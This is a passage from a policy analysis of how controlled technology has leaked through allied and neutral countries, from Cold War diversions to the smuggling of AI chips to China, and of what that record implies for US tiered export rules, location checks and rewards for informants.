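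Governments also choose what to publish. The Standard's *Illicit chip flows to Russia seen slowing* carried a Reuters interview in which an American official said the traffic had fallen but would not share the full data, citing the need to protect access to the source. In 2024 BIS blacklisted 16 addresses in Hong Kong and Turkey. Shell companies there had diverted more than $130 million in high-priority goods to Russia, according to WorldECR (2025). That total does not separate Turkey from Hong Kong.

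### Counts from the Soviet period and the Khan network

The largest count for the Cold War came from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which reported that by 1985 the United States had identified more than 300 firms in more than 30 countries as taking part in diversions to the Soviet Union. American analysts thought there were probably many more, including some that had closed after a few operations, before anyone noticed them. Most diversions went through Europe, although diversion through Asia was growing. Nearly half of the detected diversions involved computers or microelectronics.

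The Pentagon did not break down the 300 firms by country. Its "Europe" category included neutral Austria and Sweden as well as CoCom members, so the allied share could be well below the European one. The number of firms is also a poor measure of the number of smugglers. If all of Müller's 75 or so companies were on the list, they made up almost a quarter of it.

Soviet records give a rough idea of how often the technology came from allies. About 60 percent of the acquisitions the Soviets considered most important to their military research were of American origin, though their agents did not necessarily obtain them in the United States. The other 40 percent presumably came mostly from allies, which had most of the advanced industry outside the United States. But these figures cover the program that collected samples and documents, often through spies, so they are a poor guide to goods bought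 through traders. That program brought in 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware and about 100,000 documents a year, roughly nine-tenths of them unclassified.

Later networks also used allied countries. Khan's intermediaries had work for Libya done in, or shipped through, 13 countries, seven of which were Wassenaar members. North Korea has used brokers in Australia, Angola, Egypt, Italy and Japan, according to the Belfer Center's *The Long Arm*, a Harvard study of American enforcement abroad. Australia, Italy and Japan are treaty allies of the United States. These lists do not show how much each country handled.

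### What prosecutions show

There appears to be no public dataset of export-control prosecutions sorted by transit country, so the share that involved allies cannot be looked up. The US Department of Justice's *Summary of Major U.S. Export Enforcement, Economic Espionage, and Sanctions-Related Criminal Cases* (2019) covers only "some of the major" prosecutions since 2016, and the department described its list for 2007 to 2013 as a snapshot. OpenSanctions publishes a dataset of the companies and people BIS has penalized, but does not organize it by the route the goods took.

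Even a complete list of convictions would partly reflect where prosecutors had looked. A joint task force of American agencies brought 15 criminal cases in 2024, according to BIS. Few violations reach court in the European Union, so European routes would rarely appear on it.

The American prosecutions over AI chips are few enough to sort by hand. In December 2026 EconoTimes counted five, with 14 defendants, and described the routes in four:

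- In Los Angeles, the shipments were labeled for Malaysia or Singapore.
- In Florida, prosecutors allege that the chips went through Malaysia and Thailand, according to the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney.
- In Houston, workers at an American warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a brand that did not exist.
- In the Super Micro case, the servers went through Taiwan to the unnamed Company-1.

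Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reported that Company-1 is in Bangkok and that a key company in Thailand's national AI effort is the suspect. Its sources were unnamed, and prosecutors have not confirmed the identification. Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States but is not in the Wassenaar Arrangement. If Bloomberg is right, allies were on two of the four routes, in the Florida and Super Micro cases. Singapore or Malaysia was also on two of the four.

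### How many AI chips smugglers have moved

Large-scale smuggling of AI chips seems to have begun after the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. Allen told a House committee in *Written Testimony* that there was no public evidence of it before then. By mid-2024, journalists at The Information had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which had evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. One documented order was for 2,400 H100s at $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. At that price, the eight networks would have handled at least 16,000 chips.

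CNAS made the first broad estimate, for 2024. It simulated shell companies buying small lots from resellers, and real cloud companies acting as fronts and placing large orders with server makers. It varied the number of fronts and the size of the orders, using press reports where possible. The middle result was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

The researchers also found 132 Chinese online listings for controlled chips. These implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but the researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

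ChinaTalk and Epoch AI later estimated the total. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure for 2024 into 2025. In April 2026, Epoch AI made new estimates for both years and compared them with the earlier ones. Brackets show 90 percent ranges.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
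| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| ChinaTalk | Both years | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Both years | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The estimates differ more in H100-equivalents than in chips because Epoch AI assumed that smugglers moved more of the newer models, such as the B200.

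Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it listed public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China. It then scaled the result up for undetected cases, guessing that about 25 percent are detected, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. The guess drew partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every allegation were true, a detection rate of 25 percent would imply 1.1 million smuggled H100-equivalents, and a rate of 80 percent would imply about 350,000. The middle estimate after the discounts was about 530,000.

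On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of gray-market sellers by the volume each might handle and got about 700,000. It blended the two methods to get the final figure.

Agreement among the three studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate, Epoch AI used the CNAS method for the Chinese side of its analysis, and all three relied on many of the same news reports.

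Of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the alleged cases, the Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000 and Megaspeed for another 111,000. The Megaspeed figure is based on the gap between the 136,000 processors it reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. Aperia and Li Ming, both in Singapore, account for about 16,000 more.

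On these figures, half the alleged volume went through a company that Bloomberg places in Thailand, and about 45 percent went through companies in Singapore, mostly to Malaysia. An ally therefore handled either half of the traffic or very little, depending largely on whether Bloomberg identified that company correctly.

Trade statistics offer a separate check on Malaysia. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI said the gap was consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the $18,000 to $25,000 per H100-equivalent implied by the Super Micro and Aperia cases, $3 billion would buy 120,000 to 170,000 H100-equivalents, or about a fifth to a quarter of Epoch AI's estimated total. Part of the gap may have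 an innocent explanation, since customs services record imports by where the goods were made, and servers assembled in Malaysia can reach China from elsewhere.

None of these estimates includes the dies that TSMC unknowingly made for Huawei. By its specifications, a processor with one such die has roughly a third of the computing power of an H100, so two million dies would equal about 650,000 H100s. If Huawei managed to use most of them, this one Taiwanese company supplied about as much computing power as all the smugglers together.

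### A diversion rate, worked through

The diversion rate for AI chips is the number smuggled to China divided by the number lawfully sent to countries other than China. Smuggled chips count in both numbers, because most of them first went to a third country with apparently valid paperwork.

By King's count, described in the previous section, about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips were sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. In Epoch AI's data on large computing clusters, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's capacity and China had 15 percent as of May 2025. Applying the remaining tenth to King's total gives about 2 million H100-equivalents in all other countries. Adding the 660,000 that smugglers are thought to have moved brings the total sent abroad to 2.66 million, so the diverted share would be 25 percent.

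| Lawful chips still outside China | Low (290,000 smuggled) | Middle (660,000) | High (1.6 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million, in third countries | 13% | 25% | 44% |
| 4 million, if third countries hold a fifth of the world's chips | 7% | 14% | 29% |
| 17 million, including the United States | 2% | 4% | 9% |

A quarter is probably too high. The cluster data may miss many smaller installations outside the United States, which is why the second row doubles their share. Some smuggled chips also went straight from American warehouses without entering another country's lawful trade. But a quarter could also be too low, because The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total of just over 15 million, which would make the middle rate 31 percent.

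The last row gives a much lower rate because it counts chips that never left the United States. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. No one has publicly accused them of reselling chips to China. Smugglers drew on a much smaller group of buyers, so the first two rows describe the risk better.

These are averages for every country outside the United States and China. Most of the alleged diversions went through Thailand, Singapore and Malaysia, so the rates there must be well above average. The rates in Japan and Germany must be well below average, unless smuggling there has gone unnoticed.

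### Would allies appear often anyway?

Allies may appear in so many cases because they handle so much of the trade. In 1985 CoCom countries bought more than 60 percent of American exports, and the Soviet bloc less than 1 percent, according to the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*.

Suppose allies receive 60 percent of controlled exports and lose 1 percent of them to diversion, while neutral countries receive 5 percent and lose 5 percent of them. Of every 10,000 items exported, 60 would be diverted through allies and 25 through neutrals. Allies would account for about 70 percent of these diversions even though their diversion rate was a fifth of the neutral rate.

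This could explain much of the Cold War record, though not all of it. Canada and Japan were the largest CoCom buyers of American goods, so Western Europe's share of American exports to CoCom members was well below 60 percent, yet most diversions went through Europe. Europe also bordered the Soviet bloc and contained the neutral states, so its large share of diversions does not show that its CoCom members were careless.

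In the Russian case, Turkey's location and the fact that its government had not joined the sanctions explain its role better than trade volume does. Turkey is only the EU's fifth-largest trading partner, but according to the ifo Institute's figures it handled 36 percent of the EU goods that reached Russia indirectly.

The AI chip cases also fit the argument poorly, though they reflect better on most allies. Japan lawfully buys many chips, but the only smuggling traced through it in these cases involved eight servers. Singapore received less than 2 percent of Nvidia's shipments.

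Alliance with the United States may have little effect either way. *The Long Arm* summarizes a study of how thirty countries carried out UN Resolution 1540, the export-control mandate that followed the Khan affair. The study found that administrative capacity mattered, but found no evidence that strategic partners of the United States made more effort.

Easy paperwork seems to matter more. According to prosecutors in the Los Angeles case, exporting chips to Malaysia or Singapore did not require a license at the time. A trader looks for a country that can import and re-export controlled goods with little scrutiny. Allies have often been able to import such goods easily because exporting countries trusted them.

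### The cases side by side

The Taiwan case takes up two rows because the dies and the servers came to light separately.

| Case | Role | What the government knew | First shipment to exposure | Who exposed it | Penalty | Reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAX computers, 1983 | Transit | No sign it knew | Under a year | Customs officers | Müller's outcome unclear | Tighter re-export controls in neutral states |
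| Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg | Maker | Deceived, by most accounts | 4 years | Insider, then US intelligence | Trade and purchasing bans | Longer sentences and more licensing staff in Japan |
| Khan network | Maker | Dutch officials had warnings by 1976 | About 3 years for Dutch parts, 8 for Libya | Insider, then intelligence | Khan's conviction overturned, short terms for suppliers | Nuclear dual-use controls, Resolution 1540 |
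| Israeli arms for China | Maker and approver | Licensed the sales | 3 years from the Phalcon contract to the US objection | US officials | Compensation to China, suspended US projects | New law and licensing office |
| Electronics for Russia | Transit | Turkey probably knew | About a year | Journalists and economists | US blacklisting of Turkish firms | Turkish customs blocks |
| Huawei's dies | Maker | No sign it knew | Not public | Technical research firm | None announced for TSMC | US foundry rule, Taiwanese blacklist |
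| Super Micro servers | Transit | No sign it knew | 1 to 2 years | Not public | One guilty plea, other cases pending | None reported in Taiwan |
| Servers through Singapore | Transit | No sign it knew | About 15 months | Anonymous tip | Cases pending | Malaysian permits |
| Rented chips | Host | Renting was legal | Not applicable | Journalists | None | US license rule, 2026 |

Private deception is the most common pattern. Israel is the only clear example in the table of a government that knowingly approved its firms' sales. France also knowingly approved Forest Line's mill sales in the 1970s, but that became widely known only because the Norwegian police were investigating a different company.

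No licensing office is publicly known to have discovered a diversion from its own files. Customs officers stopped some shipments, but insiders and outside researchers exposed more of the schemes. Frits Veerman warned about Khan years before the Dutch government opened an inquiry, and Hitori Kumagai wrote to CoCom after losing his job. No case is known to have started with a complaint from a rival firm, although Toshiba Machine employees pointed to Forest Line once they were in trouble themselves. The National Academies panel thought businesspeople were the most likely to notice a suspicious buyer, and criticized government agencies for seldom asking them.

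The people who arranged the sales have usually faced light penalties, and many lived in countries that would not extradite them. According to Belfer Center researchers, most American legal assistance agreements allow extradition only if the conduct is also a crime in the other country, and breaking American export rules often is not. Smuggling profits are large compared with these penalties. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported AI chip cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its controls.

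Reforms generally followed exposure, and often American pressure as well. According to *The Long Arm*, the United Arab Emirates passed an export-control law in 2007 and Malaysia did so in 2010, both only after the United States had threatened sanctions. Malaysia tightened its rules again after the server cases, and the Lowy Institute's *Southeast Asia's semiconductor lifeline under threat amid regional rivalry* presents the smuggling as the trigger. About fourteen years after Resolution 1540, only 84 of the UN's 193 members had laws covering transshipment.

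The older and newer cases differ mainly in what the allied firms did. Toshiba Machine, Kongsberg, the Dutch suppliers and the Israeli arms makers sold their own products. In the AI chip cases, apart from TSMC's, firms in allied and partner countries handled or hosted American-designed equipment. Those countries did not always have a law against sending it on.

The newer diversions also seem to have come to light faster, within one or two years, while most of the earlier ones took three to eight. Researchers now have better trade data, and orders worth billions of dollars are hard to hide. But the comparison favors the recent cases, because the table cannot yet include a scheme that began in 2024 and will take ten years to discover.

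## What the record implies for tiered access to AI chips

A tiered regime makes controlled goods easier or harder to get depending on how much the exporting government trusts the buyer or the buyer's country. The United States adopted one for AI chips in January 2025, withdrew it that May and introduced a narrower one in November 2026. Both had Cold War precedents. The eight cases offer a rough test of whether such rankings match where technology has leaked.

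### Favored treatment in the Cold War

Switzerland and Finland earned their "Gold Card" status under section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act by meeting conditions that CoCom had drawn up for outsiders. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a country had to do five things:

- issue import certificates and confirm deliveries;
- control re-exports of goods from CoCom members;
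- control its own exports of the same kinds of goods;
- allow checks before a license and after a shipment;
- cooperate in enforcement, including the policing of transshipment and free trade zones.

The United States had nine licensing benefits and granted them a few at a time as a country made progress. By December 1990, Switzerland and Finland had eight each, Austria had four and Sweden had three. South Korea signed an agreement in 1987, but its parliament did not ratify it until 1989, and the country's first benefits were due only in late 1990.

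Singapore had two benefits from October 1987, but they were worth little. One let American firms sell to Singapore's government agencies without individual licenses. The other was almost redundant because of a broader license.

Only the United States offered these rewards, which weakened section 5(k). CoCom gave cooperating countries no economic benefit and imposed no real penalty on the rest. Most members seldom restricted dual-use sales to non-communist countries, so a country that refused the American terms could often buy from Western Europe or Japan. The 1987 National Academies panel had warned that a country might profit from staying outside as "an island of unrestricted trading activity" unless the members strictly limited what they sold it.

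CoCom also tried to raise standards among its own members. In January 1988, after the Toshiba affair, it set up a working group on a "common standard" of licensing and enforcement. The United States planned to let almost all controlled goods move between CoCom countries without individual licenses, and in June 1990 it published a draft of the license that would allow this. That month the members promised to meet the standard in full by April 1991.

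Each member had submitted an analysis of its own system, and the working group summarized what needed improvement. Members also insisted that controls had to be equally effective but not necessarily identical, which made it hard to prove that anyone had fallen short. According to the National Academies (1991), British officials wanted countries to be more open about what each controlled.

Congress had created a more demanding tier. The Export Administration Act required the president to certify countries whose controls met the law's standards, after which the United States could control few exports to them. No country had been certified by 1990, so both CoCom members and neutrals still depended on benefits that American officials could grant or withhold.

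### The AI Diffusion Rule

Days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination.

Companies based in 18 trusted states could generally buy without a license: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS said it had chosen places whose governments had taken measures to prevent diversion and where firms were likely to use AI to advance the shared security interests of the United States and its allies.

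The second criterion has little to do with smuggling, which may explain some of BIS's choices. In 2025 BIS trusted Sweden but not Switzerland, although Switzerland had eight section 5(k) benefits in 1990 and Sweden only three. It also left out Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and Turkey, all former CoCom members. BIS listed the 18 trusted states without explaining how each had qualified.

At the other extreme, BIS kept its strict rules for China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Everyone else faced limits on computing power, which BIS measures as "total processing performance," a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limits can be converted into numbers of H100s.

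| Buyers outside the 18 states and the embargoed countries | Limit | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| One company, small orders without a license | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 H100s |
| One country, all ordinary licenses, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 H100s |
| One country whose government gave security assurances | Up to double | 100,000 H100s |
| One approved company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000 rising to 320,000 H100s |

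The company approvals extended an October 2024 program for individual data centers. That program also required the host government to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Under the extension, cloud companies based in the United States or a trusted state could seek a single approval covering data centers in most of the world. They could place no more than a quarter of their computing power outside the trusted states, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside them.

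The country caps would probably have hindered the largest alleged scheme. Epoch AI attributes about 141,000 H100-equivalents to the Super Micro case, nearly three times what one capped country could have imported under ordinary licenses in three years. The unnamed Southeast Asian buyer would have needed approved status to get that many chips.

The exception for small orders was easier to abuse. BIS excluded distributors from it, but a shell company could get around this by posing as an end user. Someone with ten such companies, fewer than Richard Müller used, might have collected 17,000 H100s a year.

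The conditions for the trusted states were the weakest part. A buyer there had to certify that it would not pass the chips to a company based outside the trusted group, and promise not to rent such companies enough computing power to train the largest models. The buyers accused in Singapore and Taiwan allegedly made similar promises about resale and broke them. BIS wrote that some risk remained even with an approved company in an allied state with strong controls.

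The rule was never tested, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." But the Trump administration did not give up on sorting countries by trust. Jeffery Kessler, who ran BIS, promised to share AI technology with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

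In January 2026 BIS relaxed even the lowest tier by reviewing applications to sell certain chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive. Lawful supply could reduce demand for smuggled chips, but only for the models the rule covers.

### The rule of November 2026

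The replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally abolishes most of the earlier rule. It requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau says present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

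The new requirement exempts companies in the five countries that are headquartered in the United States or have an American parent, if the exporter reports the sales. The alleged smuggling gives some support for this exemption, since nobody has publicly accused the big American cloud companies of reselling chips to China.

The rule also covers renting. A license is now required anywhere in the world if the seller knows the chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million in total processing performance, or about 760 H100s, counted across linked data centers. The chips INF Tech rented in Jakarta total more than seven times that.

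The control also applies if a data center takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Operators that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions." BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule does not ban renting outright.

BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what to show shoppers or social media users. ByteDance presumably needs chips for such systems as well as for training advanced models, so an operator serving it might have to start monitoring which kind of work ByteDance was doing.

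BIS issued the rule under political pressure. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the Commerce Department as rushing to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) notes that Commerce imposed the rule without the usual advance notice and comment. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the text may change after that.

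Similarly, according to Wallerstein and Snyder, the Toshiba affair ended any serious consideration of relaxing American controls for the rest of the Reagan administration. Controls written after a scandal tend to target the route it exposed, but the next diversion may use a different one.

### Which of the 18 trusted states appear in the cases

Thirteen of the 18 states on the 2025 list appear in the eight cases as a maker, a transit point, a host or an approver. The table leaves out states that appear only because Müller registered companies there.

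| State | Role | What and when |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Host | Rented AI chips planned for Sydney, 2025 |
| Britain | Maker | Inverters for Pakistan, 1978 |
| Finland | Transit | Western technology for the Soviet Union, 1970s and 1980s |
| France | Maker and approver | Propeller mills for Soviet shipyards, from the 1970s |
| Germany | Transit and maker | VAX computers, 1983; nuclear equipment for Pakistan and Libya |
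| Italy | Maker or transit | Work for Libya's centrifuges, early 2000s |
| Japan | Maker, transit and host | Propeller mills, 1983–84; eight AI servers, 2025–26; chips rented in Osaka |
| Netherlands | Maker | Centrifuge designs and parts for Pakistan, from the mid-1970s |
| Norway | Maker | Machine-tool controllers, 1974–84 |
| South Korea | Maker or transit | Work for Libya's centrifuges, early 2000s |
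| Spain | Maker or transit | Work for Libya's centrifuges, early 2000s |
| Sweden | Transit | VAX computers, 1983 |
| Taiwan | Maker and transit | Huawei's chip dies, found in 2024; AI servers, 2024–26 |

Canada, Denmark, Ireland and New Zealand do not appear in any of the eight cases. Belgium does not either, although it was on the route of a shipment that American officials uncovered in 1986.

The presence of 13 of the 18 states in the table is weak evidence of how risky they are now. Most of the entries are at least twenty years old, and Japan, Norway and the Netherlands tightened their controls after the scandals. The entries also vary greatly in seriousness. Spain appears because companies there did work for Libya or handled the goods, whereas Dutch companies supplied Pakistan for decades. Renting chips in Australia and Japan was legal. The states listed are also large industrial economies,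 which would appear often in any set of diversions, and the table does not show how much they exported without diversion.

A state can even appear in the record of diversions because its authorities enforced export controls. West German and Swedish customs officers seized much of the VAX shipment, and Norwegian police uncovered most of what is known about Kongsberg's sales. If the United States lowered a country's status for every known diversion, governments would have a reason to stop looking for diversions.

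The table shows that alliance with the United States has not been a reliable sign that goods are safe from diversion. Only Taiwan, Japan and Australia appear in the AI chip cases, and Taiwan is by far the most important. The dies TSMC unknowingly made for Huawei may have equaled about 650,000 H100s, thirteen times the cap that the AI Diffusion Rule set for a country outside the trusted group.

The five countries in the November 2026 rule match the AI chip cases better. Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand appear in smuggling allegations, although some of the evidence about Thailand comes from unnamed sources. Brazil appears in none of the cases, and the rule's summary gives no separate reason for including it. Thailand is a treaty ally, so BIS evidently did not treat alliance as a guarantee against smuggling. BIS left out Taiwan, where prosecutors have charged nine people. This may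 be because so much of the lawful chip trade passes through the island that licensing all of it would be impractical.

### Why blocked chips may take another route

A license requirement in one group of countries can push smugglers toward another group. The size of this effect is unknown, but an invented example shows how much it could matter.

Suppose trusted states receive 1,000,000 chips and lose 0.5 percent, or 5,000, to diversion. Other states receive 200,000 and lose 5 percent, or 10,000, which brings the total to 15,000. If the exporting government then requires licenses for the other states and this blocks half of their diversions, how much the total falls depends on how many of those 5,000 chips smugglers buy through trusted states instead.

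| Blocked chips rerouted | Diverted through trusted states | Diverted through other states | Total diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 2,500 | 7,500 | 5,000 | 12,500 |
| 4,000 | 9,000 | 5,000 | 14,000 |
| All 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |

If smugglers reroute 4,000 chips, the licenses reduce total diversion by only 1,000 chips, or about 7 percent. Officials who looked only at the licensed countries would see diversion fall by half and think the policy had worked. The trusted states' share of diversions would rise from a third to 64 percent, but their diversion rate would be only 0.9 percent, low enough to escape notice.

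Checks that caught one in fifteen diverted chips in every country would also stop 1,000 chips. Smugglers would have no obviously easier country to move to, but the checks would cover six times as many chips as the licenses.

Smugglers have often changed routes. Khan's associates moved to places with weaker controls, and Huawei's dies apparently came through Sophgo once TSMC could no longer supply it directly. High AI server prices in China also leave smugglers plenty of money to pay another intermediary.

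Smugglers will not necessarily reroute through trusted states, however. They have to find new buyers, who may be more closely watched, and each new company adds to the risk of getting caught. It is too early to know whether the license requirement in the November 2026 rule will shift more traffic to countries like Japan.

### Judging companies as well as countries

A country's tier is weak evidence about a particular buyer. American rules already depend on more than the buyer's location, since BIS requires a license for any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operates. The AI Diffusion Rule went further by letting a company in a capped country win approval for better access if it met security conditions and disclosed its dealings with Chinese military and government bodies.

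This approach works best for large data-center companies, which have buildings, lenders and reputations to lose, and less well for a trader with a new company and a rented office. Company records can also mislead, as they apparently did about who controlled Megaspeed.

BIS could instead base trust on a company's record. New buyers would start with small orders and could place larger ones after inspectors had found the earlier chips in use. If Flying Tiger, the Taiwanese dealer, had been limited to eight servers until someone had seen the first ones running, the fraud alleged against it would have been much less profitable.

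### Checks after delivery and location checks

In 1991 the National Academies proposed that CoCom concentrate less on refusing licenses and more on checking that buyers kept to the agreed use. The panel thought such checks need not be adversarial or cover every sale. But according to Wallerstein and Snyder, no other country had agreed since the quarrel over Soviet gas equipment to carry out intrusive checks on how foreign buyers used its dual-use exports.

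Inspections also have to be hard to fool. Inspectors could detect replicas like those alleged in the Super Micro case by switching on machines chosen at random. Unannounced visits would help too, but American inspectors usually need the host government's agreement to inspect a foreign warehouse.

The countries themselves could do some of the work. A May article from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) argued that Singapore should move from assumed to "verified trust." According to the article, officials watch goods entering and leaving the country more closely than goods in warehouses, where traders can relabel and redirect them. It proposed tracing high-risk goods from arrival to departure. This would address the kind of repacking that American prosecutors allege, but officials still would not know whether the buyer had told the truth about its plans.

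Physical trackers are another way to follow a shipment. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) links to an August 2025 report that the United States had embedded trackers in some AI chip shipments. Trackers are useful for catching a particular suspect, but they are a poor way to watch hundreds of thousands of chips for years because smugglers can find and remove them.

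A more ambitious idea is to check the location of the chips themselves. The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require such checks for controlled chips. In one common design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. The nearest part of China is more than 1,800 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip that replied that quickly to a server there could not be in China.

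Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. An honest owner's chip might therefore fail the test if its connection is slow, while a chip smuggled into China could pass only if someone extracted its key or otherwise defeated its security. Chips that are switched off or disconnected cannot respond, so the rules would have to set how long a chip could stay offline before an inspection.

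Location checks would have exposed the Super Micro replicas immediately, because a replica has no key. They could also have helped establish where Megaspeed's missing processors went. They would not have affected Huawei's dies, which went into Huawei's own processor, or the chips that Chinese companies rent, whose locations would correctly show as Osaka or Jakarta.

### Rewards for insiders

Informants helped expose the Toshiba, Khan and Singapore cases. None of the informants is known to have received a reward, and one of them, Frits Veerman, lost his job.

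In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report violations a share of the resulting fines. Since fines can reach twice the value of a transaction, a tip about a $100 million sale could in principle lead to a $200 million fine. A tenth of that, $20 million, might tempt an employee who knew the servers in a warehouse were fake.

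A shell company can close before it pays a fine, so rewards tied to fines would mainly encourage reports about large firms such as server makers, cloud companies and foundries. The United States would have to use public funds to pay for tips about small traders, and protect informants who live abroad. It would also receive false tips from business rivals and former employees, as does any system that relies on informants.

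### Losing and regaining a place

A tier influences a government's behavior only if the government can lose its place or win a better one. The Cold War system rewarded progress step by step but had no real penalty for countries that refused to cooperate. The November 2026 rule does the reverse. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status, but its summary of the rule does not say what the five listed countries must do to get off the list.

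Published conditions would make the system fairer and probably more effective. The five CoCom requirements are a reasonable start, because each describes something a government does rather than how many diversions have come to light. A country could lose its place if it refused inspections or ignored evidence from another government. It could return by passing the missing law or prosecuting the people involved. The United States did something like this with Israel after 2005, when it restored joint military projects in stages as Israel kept its promises.

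By this standard, Malaysia would have a good argument for better treatment, because it has required permits for AI chips since July 2025 and has seized some chips. Singapore has prosecuted more people but still does not enforce American export controls as such, and the current rule treats the two countries alike.

The conditions would have to apply to the United States too. Downgrading Singapore for failing to convict smugglers would be unreasonable if the missing evidence was in Super Micro's files in California.

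### The costs of sorting countries

Export controls are expensive even when they work. Wallerstein and Snyder report that in 1985 the United States exported about $62 billion of dual-use manufactured goods under license, roughly 40 percent of its manufactured exports. A consultant to the National Academies estimated that export controls cost the American economy $9.3 billion that year. Most AI chip exporters now face fewer licenses than exporters did then, but each chip is worth far more, and a delay can leave an expensive data center idle.

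The November 2026 rule also shifts business toward American firms. An unnamed Thai industry source told The Nation Thailand that local operators would face higher costs, longer purchasing times and more checks on their customers, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google could use the exclusion for American companies. The source may have had an interest in the matter, but the American advantage follows from the rule itself. This advantage revives an old European suspicion that Washington uses security controls to help its own companies.

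Buyers may respond by avoiding American products. In the 1980s some foreign manufacturers looked for non-American parts to keep their goods outside American re-export rules, though Wallerstein and Snyder call the evidence largely anecdotal. Data center operators have less choice while China exports few AI chips, but a country that later builds its data centers around Chinese chips will be hard to win back.

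Controls can also cause resentment among allies, as they did in the quarrel over Soviet gas equipment. Any government might object to a rule that requires a Bangkok data center to get Washington's permission to keep serving a Chinese customer. Inspections and location checks raise the same objection more strongly, because they let a foreign agency see inside private buildings. The United States needs these governments to supply evidence and make arrests, so a rule that angers them may weaken enforcement.

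Ranking countries is still a sensible way to begin. BIS has a small enforcement budget and cannot investigate every buyer. A customs officer can read a destination on a form, whereas tracing a company's owners may take months. Most of the smuggling alleged so far has also gone through a few countries in Southeast Asia. A license application also makes the buyer state in writing who will use the chips, and prosecutors have repeatedly relied on false statements of this kind.

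Stopping there and treating the remaining countries as safe would be dangerous. Neither the 2025 rule nor the 2026 rule would have required a license for Flying Tiger's 130 servers, because the company and its supposed customer were both in Taiwan. Random inspections in trusted states would cost far less than licensing every sale there, and one visit to switch on the servers could have exposed Flying Tiger's order.
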